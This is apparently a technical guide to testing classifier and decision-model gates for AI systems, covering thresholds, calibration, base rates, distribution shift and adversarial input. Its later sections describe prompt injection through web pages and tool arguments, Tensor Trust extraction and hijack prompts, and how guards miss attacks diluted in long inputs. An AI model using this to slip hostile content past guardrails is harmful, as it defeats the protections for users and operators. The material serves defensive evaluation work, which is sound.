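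The rule doubled Jev's cost. Jev was underconfident and often put too much probability on the level above the right one, so the rule moved many correctly rated tickets up a level. The rule also moved half of Kev-9B's correct answers to a wrong level. It clearly helped the two smaller Kev models, whose most probable answers were poor. Laya's lower cost could be due to chance, because the researchers built the tickets from only 15 templates.

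The damage can be greater on a yes/no question. When the penalty was 3 units for missing an angry customer and 0.5 for a false alarm, the threshold was 0.5/3.5, or 0.143. Kev-0.8B's most probable answers were nearly always right, and their total penalty was 70 units per 10,000 tickets. Applying the threshold raised the total to 3,560, exactly the same as treating every customer as angry.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the 20-to-1 cost ratio on phishing emails. With the threshold of 0.048, Jev flagged 498 of 500 emails, although about half were legitimate. The resulting cost was 4,820 units per 10,000 emails. Taking the most probable answer reduced it to 3,200, which corresponds to eight missed attacks and no false alarms. The cost difference is less certain than the number of flagged emails, because in a larger test of 3,000 emails the extra cost came from a single email template.

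A team can avoid this problem by correcting the probabilities first or by choosing the threshold directly from labelled cases. In the second method, a program tries every threshold on the calibration set, multiplies the number of misses and the number of wrong blocks by the harm each one does, and keeps the threshold with the lowest total. This only requires the model to rank the cases well, so it would have found a much better threshold for Kev-0.8B on the anger question. If the calibration set includes extra attacks, the program has to weight them back to their share of real traffic.

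A threshold chosen this way is specific to the question it was chosen on. Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold on the anger question and used it for phishing. Compared with a threshold chosen on phishing emails, this lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points for Kev-0.8B, 11 for Kev-4B and 2 for Kev-9B. Jev's accuracy did not fall, perhaps because it separated the two groups so well on both questions that many thresholds would have worked.

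### Precision, recall and the default of 0.50

Teams often find it easier to set limits on errors than to estimate how much damage each error does. Precision is the share of blocked or flagged cases that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the gate catches. A guardrail that blocks 50 requests, 40 of them attacks, and misses another 10 attacks has 80% precision and 80% recall. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

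*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. The models had to find logs with an error, such as a failed booking or a missed handoff to a person, and the researchers compared their answers with human labels. The default is to flag a log when its estimated probability of failure is at least 0.50, and Husain and Saha noticed that developers often keep this threshold without checking it.

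They give a simple example of what can go wrong. If a model gives every failed log 0.40 and every good log 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the default catches no failures. In the test itself, they chose thresholds that maximized the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The choice of threshold made the most difference for Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash. However, d1, Clef Flash and Jev could not reach the researchers' minimum of 80% for both precision and recall at any threshold. OpenAI's model, Perplexity's model and Liquid's d1-ultra could each reach it with a suitable threshold.

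The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight, but a gate's false alarms and missed errors are rarely equally harmful. A team that cares more about precision or recall can set a minimum for that one and then maximize the other. A hundred logs are too few to be sure which models meet such a minimum. If 40 of them contained errors and a model caught 32, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be between about 64% and 91%.

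### The base rate changes precision

The earlier example of a guardrail tested on extra attacks showed that precision depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. With a base rate b, a recall r and a share f of harmless cases that the gate wrongly blocks,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a filter catches 66% of attacks and wrongly removes 0.67% of harmless emails. The table shows what happens to 10,000 emails at three base rates.

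| Share of attacks | Attacks removed | Harmless emails removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,300 | 33 | 99% |
| 1% | 66 | 66 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 67 | 9% |

The filter is the same in the second row, but half of the emails it removes there are harmless. If a filter has 99% precision on a balanced test, its precision falls to 50% when 1% of emails are attacks, whatever its recall. To keep 99% precision at that base rate, this filter could remove only about one in every 15,000 harmless emails.

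The base rate also changes what the model's probabilities mean. If half the emails in a test set are attacks, and nine in ten of the emails that the model scores at 0.9 are attacks, the odds of an attack in that group are 9 to 1. When attacks fall from 50% to 1% of the traffic, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, so only about 8% of the emails scored at 0.9 will be attacks. This assumes that the attacks and the harmless emails stay the same and only their proportions change. A team that calibrates on a test set with extra attacks has to make this correction before it applies the cost rule.

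### Abnormal's test at 99% precision

Abnormal removes an email from the inbox when its system classifies it as an attack, so each false alarm can hide an important message from a customer. The company therefore compared models by the share of attacks they catch at 99% precision. It tested 40 models: Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API, 34 open decision models that it ran itself, and two ordinary language models, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

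The test used 1,985 synthetic emails that Abnormal has not published. The company wrote them to match the types and warning signs of real emails that are hard to classify, including harmless ones that look like attacks. Every model received the same information and answered three questions in one request: whether the email was an attack, what kind of mail it was, and what type of attack it was, if it was one.

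At 99% precision, most models, including every open model as released, caught only a small fraction of the attacks. But OpenAI's Decisions API caught most of the attacks that GPT-6 Luna, the model it is built on, caught at maximum reasoning effort, and it was much cheaper and faster. Jev's main advantage was its low price. It was the best calibrated model but did not have the highest recall, because recall at a fixed precision depends on how well a model ranks attacks above harmless inputs.

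Abnormal also ran Luna as an ordinary language model with low reasoning effort. It matched the Decisions API on average precision, a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, but caught far fewer attacks at 99% precision. For example, suppose two models rank the same emails, 100 of which are attacks. The first ranks 80 attacks at the top, then 53 harmless emails, then the other 20 attacks. The second ranks two harmless emails at the top, followed by all 100 attacks. Both have an average precision of about 93%. The first model can catch 80 attacks without a false alarm, but the second can't reach 99% precision at any threshold, because even if it flags all 100 attacks, its precision is 100/102, or about 98%.

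A buyer should therefore compare models at the precision the gate needs. Goehausen and others (2026), cited by Sharma and colleagues, argue for testing guardrails at the same threshold on every dataset. A vendor that chooses a new threshold for each dataset will get results that look better than those of a gate with one fixed threshold.

Abnormal also spent about $200 training the open model Kev-4B on 60,000 examples from various classification tasks, which included none of the test emails. The model's recall at 99% precision rose from 7% to 66%, the highest in the test. The same training made it much worse at naming the type of attack, a question the examples did not cover.

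The ranking at the top is uncertain. The trained Kev-4B had a recall of 65.5% (95% interval 49.8% to 80.2%), and the language model Sonnet 5.5, at maximum effort, had 49.9% (45.5% to 83.2%). The intervals are wide, even with 637 attacks in the test, because the threshold depends on a few harmless emails with high scores. At 65.5% recall and 99% precision, the trained model could wrongly flag only about six of the roughly 950 harmless emails. Adding or removing two or three high-scoring harmless emails could therefore move the threshold a long way.

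Abnormal calculated precision as if half of all mail were attacks, but noted that the real share is far lower. If 1% of mail were attacks, the trained model would remove about as many legitimate emails as attacks. Abnormal's results can be used to compare models, but not to predict how many false alarms a customer would see.

### Error and coverage

Precision and recall suit a gate that looks for one kind of harmful case. For a router with many destinations, a more useful measure is coverage at an acceptable error rate, where coverage is the share of cases the router decides itself. Choosing which cases to decide and which to pass on is called selective prediction.

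A team can plot error against coverage by sorting its labelled cases from highest confidence to lowest and calculating the share of errors among the accepted cases as it accepts more. Suppose a team tests a router on 1,000 labelled messages. The router gets 8 wrong (2%) among its 400 most confident answers, 35 wrong (5%) among the top 700, and 150 wrong (15%) among all 1,000. If the team can tolerate a 5% error rate, the router can handle the 70% of messages it is most confident about and pass on the rest.

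Two tasks with the same overall error can have very different curves. *Jev-ToM* (2026) tested Jev on questions about what the characters in short stories know or believe. Jev was wrong on about 40% of questions in each of two collections, OpenToM and SimpleToM. Keeping only the more confident half of its answers lowered the error to 23.3% on OpenToM but only to 35.3% on SimpleToM.

Rafe and Das measured the highest coverage at which the error stayed at or below 5%:

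| Model | CLINC-150 (150 intents) | typed-decisions (workflows) | Four social-science tasks, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93% | 13% | 0% |
| Kev-9B | 61% | 12% | 0% |
| Nimble-9B | 66% | 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (label-likelihood baseline) | 86% | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B (label-likelihood baseline) | 98% | 28% | 0% |

Jev could route almost all of the virtual assistant requests by itself, but it could answer only about one in eight questions about invoices, security incidents and similar workflows. It could answer practically none of the social-science questions, such as whether a discussion will turn into a personal attack. On those questions, at least a fifth of every decision model's most confident 10% of answers were wrong, so no threshold would have made a useful gate.

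Accuracy alone doesn't predict coverage. Jev and Qwen3.6-27B both agreed with about 73% of the reference labels in typed-decisions, but Qwen could decide three times as many cases at a 5% error rate because its errors had lower confidence. Jev's probabilities are rounded to two decimals, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen's coverage stayed at 42% when the researchers rounded its probabilities the same way.

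The same confidence rule can keep very different shares of cases on different tasks. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* applied one selection rule to Jev's answers on several medical tasks. The rule kept most cases on one task and almost none on others.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged, but it doesn't always remove many errors. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), Jev made decisions for an AI agent and passed the doubtful ones on. With a threshold of 0.5, it made 69.1% of the decisions itself, and 250 of these 251 decisions were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced its share to 43.9%, although there was only one known error to remove.

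### Confirming the threshold on other cases

A threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones, because the search tends to pick one that happened to let through few errors in that sample. The team therefore has to measure the errors on its final test set.

Rafe and Das did this with separate cases and a target of at most 5% errors. Jev's threshold met the target on CLINC-150, where it accepted 93% of cases and 4.9% of these were wrong. It narrowly missed the target on typed-decisions, where it accepted 17% of cases and 5.8% of these were wrong. The CLINC-150 result is still uncertain, because the upper limit for the true error rate was 6.6%. For nearly every model on both benchmarks, the data could not rule out a true error rate above 5%.

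Abnormal made the same check on its trained model. With a threshold chosen on separate emails, precision was 98.6% instead of 99%. This means 1.4% of the removed emails were harmless instead of 1%, or 40% more false alarms for the same number removed.

If a team has too few labelled cases for a separate test set, it can use five-fold cross-validation, which Husain and Saha recommend. The team divides the cases into five parts, each with the same share of failures, then chooses a threshold on four parts and tests it on the fifth. It repeats this until it has tested on each part once. If the five thresholds are far apart, the team needs more labels before it can rely on any of them.

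### What a test without errors can prove

A gate that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 with one error and about 6.3 with two.

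The newsletter Tech Trenches describes a test of Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks hidden in material that AI agents read. When the gate accepted only answers with at least 0.90 for either yes or no, it decided 41.1% of the cases (about 454) and made no errors. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/454, or 0.66%. A service that makes a million such decisions a day could make up to 6,600 errors daily.

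This limit applies only if the developer set the 0.90 threshold before looking at the results. It also combines two kinds of error, wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking. If 400 of the 454 accepted answers were correct detections of attacks, only 54 would be decisions to allow, and the limit for those would be about 5.4%. A team should count allowed and blocked cases separately. The result also needs to be repeated independently, because it comes from a single developer's code repository.

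In *Jev-ToM*, a threshold of 0.90 left only 33 answers on the Hi-ToM collection, and none were wrong. With so few answers, the true error rate could still be almost 9%, and the researchers warn that they have not validated this threshold for use. Cases that share a template provide even less evidence, because a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too.

Checking that a filter meets a very strict target takes a lot of data. To show that the email filter wrongly removes at most one harmless email in 15,000, a team would need to test it on about 45,000 harmless emails with no false alarms. A team that can't collect that many can run the filter without letting it remove anything and have people check the emails it would have removed.

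### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Comparing many thresholds raises the chance that one of them looks safe by luck. Rafe and Das accounted for this with a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. They fixed 50 candidate thresholds before looking at any data. For each one, they calculated the probability of seeing so few errors among the accepted calibration cases if the true error rate were 5%. They then took the lowest threshold for which this probability was at most 0.10/50, or 0.002. The procedure gives at least a 90% chance that the error rate on new cases of the same kind will be 5% or less.

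A candidate threshold with no errors needs at least 122 accepted cases to pass, because 0.95^122 is just below 0.002. If a team tests only one threshold, 45 are enough. A team with few labels should therefore compare only a few thresholds.

The guarantee reduced Jev's coverage on CLINC-150 from 93% to 52.8%, with an actual error rate of 0.9%. On typed-decisions, coverage fell to only 8.3%. Most other models had no threshold that passed on typed-decisions. Gemma-4-31B, read through its label likelihoods, had none on either benchmark, because it gave almost every answer a probability close to 1.

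Whether the guarantee is worth the lost coverage depends on how much harm an error would do. An ordinary threshold confirmed on separate cases is probably enough if the worst result is an email sent to the wrong team. If the model approves payments that nobody can reverse, sending more cases to a person may cost less than one wrong approval. Either way, the measured error rate applies only while new cases resemble the test cases.

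## Testing on traffic that differs from the test set

The cases a gate handles in use can differ from its test cases in four ways, and each causes a different failure. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift.

- The mix of labels changes. For example, attacks make up 40% of the test set but 1% of real requests. The model ranks cases as well as before, but its probabilities of attack are now too high, and a larger share of the requests it blocks are harmless.
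- New kinds of input arrive, such as questions about a product the company has just launched. The model may rank these cases badly, and then no threshold will separate them.
- A label gets a new meaning, for example because the company cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14. Some requests now have a different right answer, so some of the team's old labels are wrong.
- The form of the input changes, because customers write in another language, attach long documents or send a different file format. The right answer stays the same, but the model may miss the evidence for it.

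### A new mix of labels

If only the mix has changed, a team can correct each probability with the odds calculation used earlier for emails scored at 0.9. With b_old as the share of positive cases in the calibration set and b_new as their share in real traffic, the general formula is

new odds = old odds × [b_new / (1 − b_new)] / [b_old / (1 − b_old)]

If attacks make up 40% of the calibration set but 1% of real traffic, the prior odds of an attack fall from 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 to 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, a factor of 66. A predicted probability of 0.9 (odds of 9) therefore becomes odds of 9/66 = 0.136, or a probability of 0.12.

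A program can also move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. The earlier threshold of 0.048, for a miss 20 times as harmful as a wrong block, becomes 0.77 on the original scale. Rounding becomes a problem at the top of that scale. An original probability of 0.98 becomes 0.43 after the correction and 0.99 becomes 0.60, so a model that returns two decimals can't produce a corrected value between those two.

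The correction is valid only if the original probabilities were calibrated and today's attacks and harmless requests resemble those in the calibration set. It fails if attacks have become rarer because a new upstream filter removes the obvious ones, since the remaining attacks are harder to detect. A team can check for such changes on recent labelled cases. If only the proportion of attacks has changed, the gate still catches the same share of attacks and wrongly blocks the same share of harmless requests, apart from chance. If either share has changed by more than chance would explain, the team needs a new calibration set.

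Sharma and colleagues tested how models handle a change in the mix of customers. They resampled 200 support tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% came from angry customers, then asked each model whether each customer was angry.

| Model | Average probability of yes at 20% / 50% / 80% angry | Accuracy at 20% / 50% / 80% angry |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.23 / 0.50 / 0.77 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Kev-9B | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.74 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
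| Kev-0.8B | 0.39 / 0.52 / 0.65 | 97% / 99% / 99% |
| Laya (typed-decisions version) | 0.26 / 0.36 / 0.45 | 94% / 85% / 73% |
| Laya (English version) | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.36 | 92% / 77% / 60% |

The models process one ticket at a time, so resampling doesn't change their answer to any ticket. The English version of Laya lost accuracy because it recognizes nearly all calm customers but, judging by these figures, only about half of the angry ones. Kev-0.8B stayed accurate, but a company that added up its probabilities to estimate the share of angry customers would get 39% when the true share was 20%. Jev and Kev-9B did well because this question is easy for them, so the test is weak evidence of how they would perform on a question they often get wrong.

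### New kinds of input

A random split puts similar cases from the same source into both the training set and the test set, so it can't measure how a classifier handles a new source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared random splits with tests on datasets left out of training, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless requests. The small classifiers took a language model's internal activations as input. With random splits, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

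At a fixed threshold, which is how a gate would use it, the classifier raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless Enron business emails when it had trained on other Enron emails and on 17.4% when it had not. These two figures come from different samples of the emails. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection, but by only 1.2 points on another.

One likely reason for the drop is that datasets are easy to tell apart. Another classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the final comparison contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a model can classify those prompts correctly just by recognizing their source. But removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the result, and Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole drop. Seven standard remedies also failed to eliminate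 it.

Results on one new source don't predict results on another, or even another model's results on the same source. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent without training on them, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found a similar drop with a different kind of detector. On three safety datasets, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 when the detector had seen examples from the same dataset, and about 0.71 when it had not.

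Finished guard models also do worse on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks with 145 written for the study. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, and the smallest drop, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, was 6.5 points. The models may have trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

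New kinds of input also build up over time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a malware classifier on the first three months of a 14-month collection and tested it on each later month. The AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so a team that watched only the AUROC would have missed two problems. A threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged up to 0.62% in a later month. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the classifier caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Retraining every month kept the false alarm rate between 0.03% and 0.19%, except for one month at 0.34%.

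A test can show such a decline only if its cases have dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a single snapshot of data can't show drift, no matter how a researcher splits it.

### A new meaning for a label

When a policy changes, a decision model is easier to update than a trained classifier, because the team can edit the definition instead of collecting new training data. This works only if the model follows the new text. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested five types of detector and found that all of them responded to general signs of a violation rather than to the rule itself. Changing the rule therefore wouldn't reliably change their answers.

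Some decision models do better. Sharma and colleagues gave models requests, each with three to five numbered policy clauses, and asked whether the request complied. Jev was right on all 300 requests and Kev-9B on 85%. The two versions of Laya were right on 71% and 74%, but always answering "no" would have been right on about 70%.

A team can test a policy change by relabelling its old cases under the new rule and running them with the new definition. Suppose the refund window shrinks from 30 days to 14, and 40 of the old requests came between 15 and 30 days after purchase. Those 40 decisions should switch from "approve" to "refuse", and the others should stay the same. If only 25 switch, the gate is still approving 15 refunds that the policy no longer allows. The prior-odds correction can't fix this, because the right answers have changed as well as their proportions. The team has to refit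 the calibration and the threshold on the new labels.

### Other languages

A guard that works in English may not work in other languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared guards built on the same base model. The one trained only on English had an average F1 score of 64.2 across the test languages, and the one trained on several languages had 81.7.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) has a more demanding test, which uses languages left out of the guard's safety training. It sorted 100 languages into eight groups by how similarly a multilingual model represents them, trained a guard on 13 widely used languages, and tested it on 11 others, including Icelandic, Hausa and Georgian. Every group contained at least one training language, so the guard had trained on a language similar to each one in the test. The prompts were also machine translations, which can be easier than what native speakers write.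 Good results would therefore not prove that a guard can handle real messages or a language unlike those it trained on.

The evidence on decision models covers only major languages. When Sharma and colleagues gave the models tickets in German, Spanish, French and Hindi, with the question still in English, Jev assigned the right priority 92% to 99% of the time, at least as often as in English. Kev-9B was right 53% to 60% of the time, and Kev-0.8B 17% to 33%.

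### Long inputs and irrelevant text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested guards on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words, each made by placing a short harmful or harmless passage inside neutral Wikipedia text. Averaged over 15 guard configurations, the share of harmful passages caught fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, while the share of harmless passages allowed fell by only 1.3 points. Almost all of the added errors were therefore fail-open. The share of harmful passages caught fell from 86.4% to 0.1% for WildGuard-7B, and from 83.7% to 68.9% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, the steadiest guard.

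Most of this loss comes from dilution, where the harmful passage makes up a smaller part of the input, rather than from length alone. In a control test, the researchers filled the input with copies of the harmful passage instead of neutral text, and the share caught fell from 85% to 68%. With neutral text, it fell from 76% to 25%. Inside the six models they examined, the share of attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) that went to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The score for "unsafe" dropped relative to the score for "safe", often by enough to change the answer.

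One remedy is to cut a long input into pieces and check each one. This raised the average performance of the six guards by 22% when the researchers adjusted the settings to the length of the input. Checking more pieces also gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and errors on different pieces are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 pieces. A team that uses this method therefore has to choose a new threshold for whole documents.

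*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found that longer inputs can also make a guard much worse at ranking harmful content above harmless content. The guard compares each input with stored, labelled examples. Its AUROC for harmful content was 0.742 on inputs of up to 256 tokens but 0.554, close to chance, on inputs of more than 1,000. Storing separate examples for short and long inputs and changing how the guard summarizes long text raised the AUROC on the long inputs to 0.828.

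Jev's accuracy was much steadier when Sharma and colleagues padded tickets with routine notes such as "customer verified email on file". On ticket priority, it stayed about the same up to 30,000 tokens. These notes were plainly irrelevant, however, and other clutter may lower Jev's accuracy, so a team should test with the kind of clutter that appears in its own inputs.

Laya cut off long inputs without warning and still returned answers, and its English version became less accurate at 8,000 tokens. The Kev models rejected most inputs beyond their limit of 8,192 tokens, which is safer because the calling program can detect a rejection. A team can test whether a model cuts off inputs without warning by putting the sentence that decides the case at the end of a long input.

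### Why low confidence is a poor alarm

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) shows why a team can't rely on a model to become unsure when it meets something unfamiliar, which would let the threshold send those cases to a person. Biswas tested four detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. Three were released detectors, and the fourth was an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B, read through the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a test with standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for a test with instructions inside emails and tables that hijack the AI system's task, for example by making it answer in another language.

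| Detector | Test | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | standalone prompts | 0.960 | 31% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hijacks in documents | 0.909 | 81% | 0.1% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | standalone prompts | 0.942 | 53% | 1.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | hijacks in documents | 0.625 | 69% | 14.5% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | standalone prompts | 0.882 | 55% | 1.0% |
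| ProtectAI-v2 | hijacks in documents | 0.424 | 69% | 39.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B still ranks most attacks above the harmless documents, but its scores have shifted downwards, so it misses four attacks in five at the old threshold. A lower threshold would catch many of them. ProtectAI-v2 misses fewer attacks, but it ranks the cases slightly worse than chance, so no threshold can make it useful here.

Biswas reports that the detectors rated the attacks they missed as harmless with an average probability of at least 0.99. Much of this follows from the low thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028 for the three released detectors. An attack that scores below such a threshold has at least a 0.972 probability of being harmless. The averages over all the hijacks, caught or missed, are stronger evidence. Prompt-Guard-2 gave the hijacks an average attack probability of 0.003, and Qwen2.5-7B gave them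 0.008. A rule that sends inputs with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 to a reviewer would therefore have let most of the hijacks through.

A model can give an option a high score even when the input is unfamiliar, because the softmax only compares the options with one another and doesn't measure whether the model has seen similar input before. An email with one hidden instruction is almost the same as an ordinary email, so the model can give "harmless" a very high score.

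Jev's confidence can stay high when no option fits, and also when information is missing. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the account type from tickets, two priority levels fitted equally well, but Jev still gave its top choice an average probability of 0.89.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found calibration errors between 0.095 and 0.258 for six released guards on benchmarks held out from the study's training data. Two of the guards, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama-Guard 4 12B, had similar Brier scores (0.119 and 0.127) but different log losses (0.40 and 1.69). Log loss grows without limit as the probability assigned to the right answer approaches zero, so Llama-Guard 4 must have assigned near-certain probabilities to more wrong answers.

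Low confidence is still worth using as a signal of error. Rafe and Das cite earlier work in which no alternative consistently beat the top probability on language tasks. But the program should also check directly observable properties of the input, such as its language, length, file type and source. If the team has never tested a combination of these, the program can send the input to a person whatever the model's confidence.

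### Side effects of fine-tuning

A team that finds a weakness may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the team's own examples. This can make the model worse at answering questions the examples don't cover. When Abnormal fine-tuned Kev-4B, the model's recall at 99% precision rose from 7% to 66%, and its calibration went from among the worst in the test to among the best. But its F1 score for naming the type of attack, averaged over the types, fell from 68 to 37. The examples had taught the model to sort mail into attack, spam, bulk mail and safe mail, and afterwards it labelled most impersonation and reconnaissance emails as scams.

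Abnormal says the improvement in detecting attacks did carry over to some other changes: labels newer than those the model trained on, and emails converted to YAML, Markdown and raw HTML. It gives no figures for this.

Fine-tuning can also improve the answers without fixing the probabilities. The guard in *UniGuard* (2026) started from a model with a calibration error of 41 points and an F1 score of 4 on PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark outside the usual prompt and response tests. A version fine-tuned without the study's two special training methods reached an F1 score of 55, but its calibration error was still 38 points. The finished guard lost only 0.35 F1 points on average across eight standard benchmarks, so fine-tuning need not do much damage to older skills. After any fine-tuning, a team should rerun the tests for every question used in the gate, and refit the corrections and thresholds.

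### Running the tests

With a hosted model, a team can't remove anything from the training data. It can still leave a group of cases out of everything it does itself, which means rewriting definitions, fitting corrections and choosing the threshold. Four tests cover most of the changes a gate will meet:

1. **Hold out a source.** Leave out every case from one mailbox, product or large customer, then test on those cases. Repeat this for each source and report the worst result as well as the average, because easy sources can hide a bad one.
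2. **Hold out the latest weeks.** Choose everything on older cases and test on each recent week separately. Don't shuffle the dates.
3. **Hold out a language.** Use real messages labelled by fluent speakers. Include a language unrelated to the ones in the calibration set.
4. **Pad the input.** Add harmless text from real traffic until the inputs reach 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 words, with the relevant part at the start, in the middle and at the end. As a control, fill the same length with copies of the relevant part.

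For each test, the team should report the AUROC, the calibration, the fail-open and fail-closed errors at the unchanged threshold, and the average probability for harmful and harmless cases separately. Prompt-Guard-2, tested on scams and misinformation hidden in documents, had a calibration error of 0.062 over all cases but 0.907 on the attacks alone, because 778 of the 838 documents were harmless. All these figures will be uncertain for a source or language with only a few dozen attacks.

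If the model still ranks the group's cases well but makes more errors, the team can fit a correction and a threshold for that group, as long as the program can recognize the group when a request arrives. If the model no longer ranks the cases well, the team has to change the question, split up the input or try another model. Until one of these fixes passes the same test, the program should send that group's cases to a person.

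## Testing with text written to change the decision

Some people who write a gate's input are trying to mislead it, unlike customers who switch languages or attach long documents. A person who wants a refund they aren't owed, a spammer whose post a filter might block, and the owner of a web page that an AI agent reads may each gain from a particular answer, and each writes part of what the model reads. A gate can handle every kind of honest input and still fail against these people, so it needs a separate test.

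### Why the judged text can influence the judgment

A decision model receives the question, the options and the text it must judge as one sequence of tokens. According to *SecJev*, the sequence for the Kev models ends with a special marker, and the model computes the scores partly from its internal state at that marker, after processing everything before it. Any word in the judged text can therefore affect the score of any option. A developer can label the text as untrusted, but the label is only more text in the same sequence and may have no effect.

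A decision model's fixed list of answers limits what an attacker can achieve. Hidden instructions in a web page can't make the model write a message or repeat a password, because it writes nothing. In *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026) planted a marker in attack pages and had ordinary language models judge them. One of these models repeated the marker in 146 of its 1,529 replies about those pages. But someone submitting a fraudulent refund request only needs the answer "approve", which is on the decision model's list.

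### Who writes which part of the input

The code around an AI agent routes requests, selects tools, decides when to search and screens untrusted content, according to *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026). Outsiders can supply text to all of these decisions, but they control different parts of the input and want different things:

| Gate | Who writes the text it judges | What that author may want |
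|---|---|---|
| Guardrail on a chatbot's prompts | the user | an answer that the rules forbid |
| Guardrail on search results | the owner of each web page | an agent that follows the page's instructions or repeats its claims |
| Router | the customer | faster service or a more expensive model |
| Approval gate | the user and the agent, which may copy from emails, files and web pages | an action that goes ahead without a person's approval |

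Influence on a decision is hardest to trace in an approval gate. *Jev in the Wild* (2026) describes pi-jev, an extension that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It sends Jev the user's request, the tool's name and the relevant arguments to determine whether the action is destructive, leaks data or goes beyond the request. The agent writes the arguments, but if it has just read a web page with hidden instructions, the page's owner may have shaped them without being named in the input. In pi-jev's default mode, a flagged call produces a warning but can still run, so a test of this gate has to count the actions that ran, not the warnings.

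Outsiders should not be able to write the question or the options, because models tend to follow instructions placed in them. Delaunay added arbitrary rules to a question about medical notes that overrode the normal answer. The four larger models in the test followed these rules in 88% to 97% of cases, and the smallest in 34%. This is useful when the developer writes the rules, but dangerous when outsiders can write them. For example, if a router chooses among tools using descriptions supplied by their makers, each maker writes part of the option list and has a reason to make its own tool look suitable. The team can avoid this by writing the descriptions itself.

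### The Tensor Trust audit

Delaunay also tested five open decision models as filters in front of a chatbot, using 250 short prompts. Half were attacks from Tensor Trust, a public collection that came out of an online game. Of these, 65 were meant to extract a secret and 60 to hijack the chatbot's instructions. The other 125 prompts were harmless. Of those, 75 were ordinary and 50 were difficult, using the vocabulary of attacks for a legitimate purpose, such as a programmer's question about passwords. Without the difficult prompts, a filter that blocks every mention of a password could do well on the test.

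The baseline was Gemma4-8B, an ordinary language model, used in two ways. Each model flagged a prompt when the probability it assigned to the prompt being an attack was at least 0.5.

| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.933 | 9.6% | 1 of 125 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.996 | 70.4% | 0 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.988 | 69.6% | 0 |
| Clef-flash (9B) | 0.996 | 80.0% | 0 |
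| Clef (27B) | 0.998 | 95.2% | 0 |
| Gemma4-8B (label-likelihood baseline) | 0.996 | 63.2% | 0 |
| Gemma4-8B (written answer) | 0.958 | 60.8% | 0 |

There were no false alarms on the 125 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The 95% interval for the true false-alarm rate reaches 2.9%, and at that rate a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 2,900 of them. For the 50 difficult prompts alone, the interval reaches about 7%.

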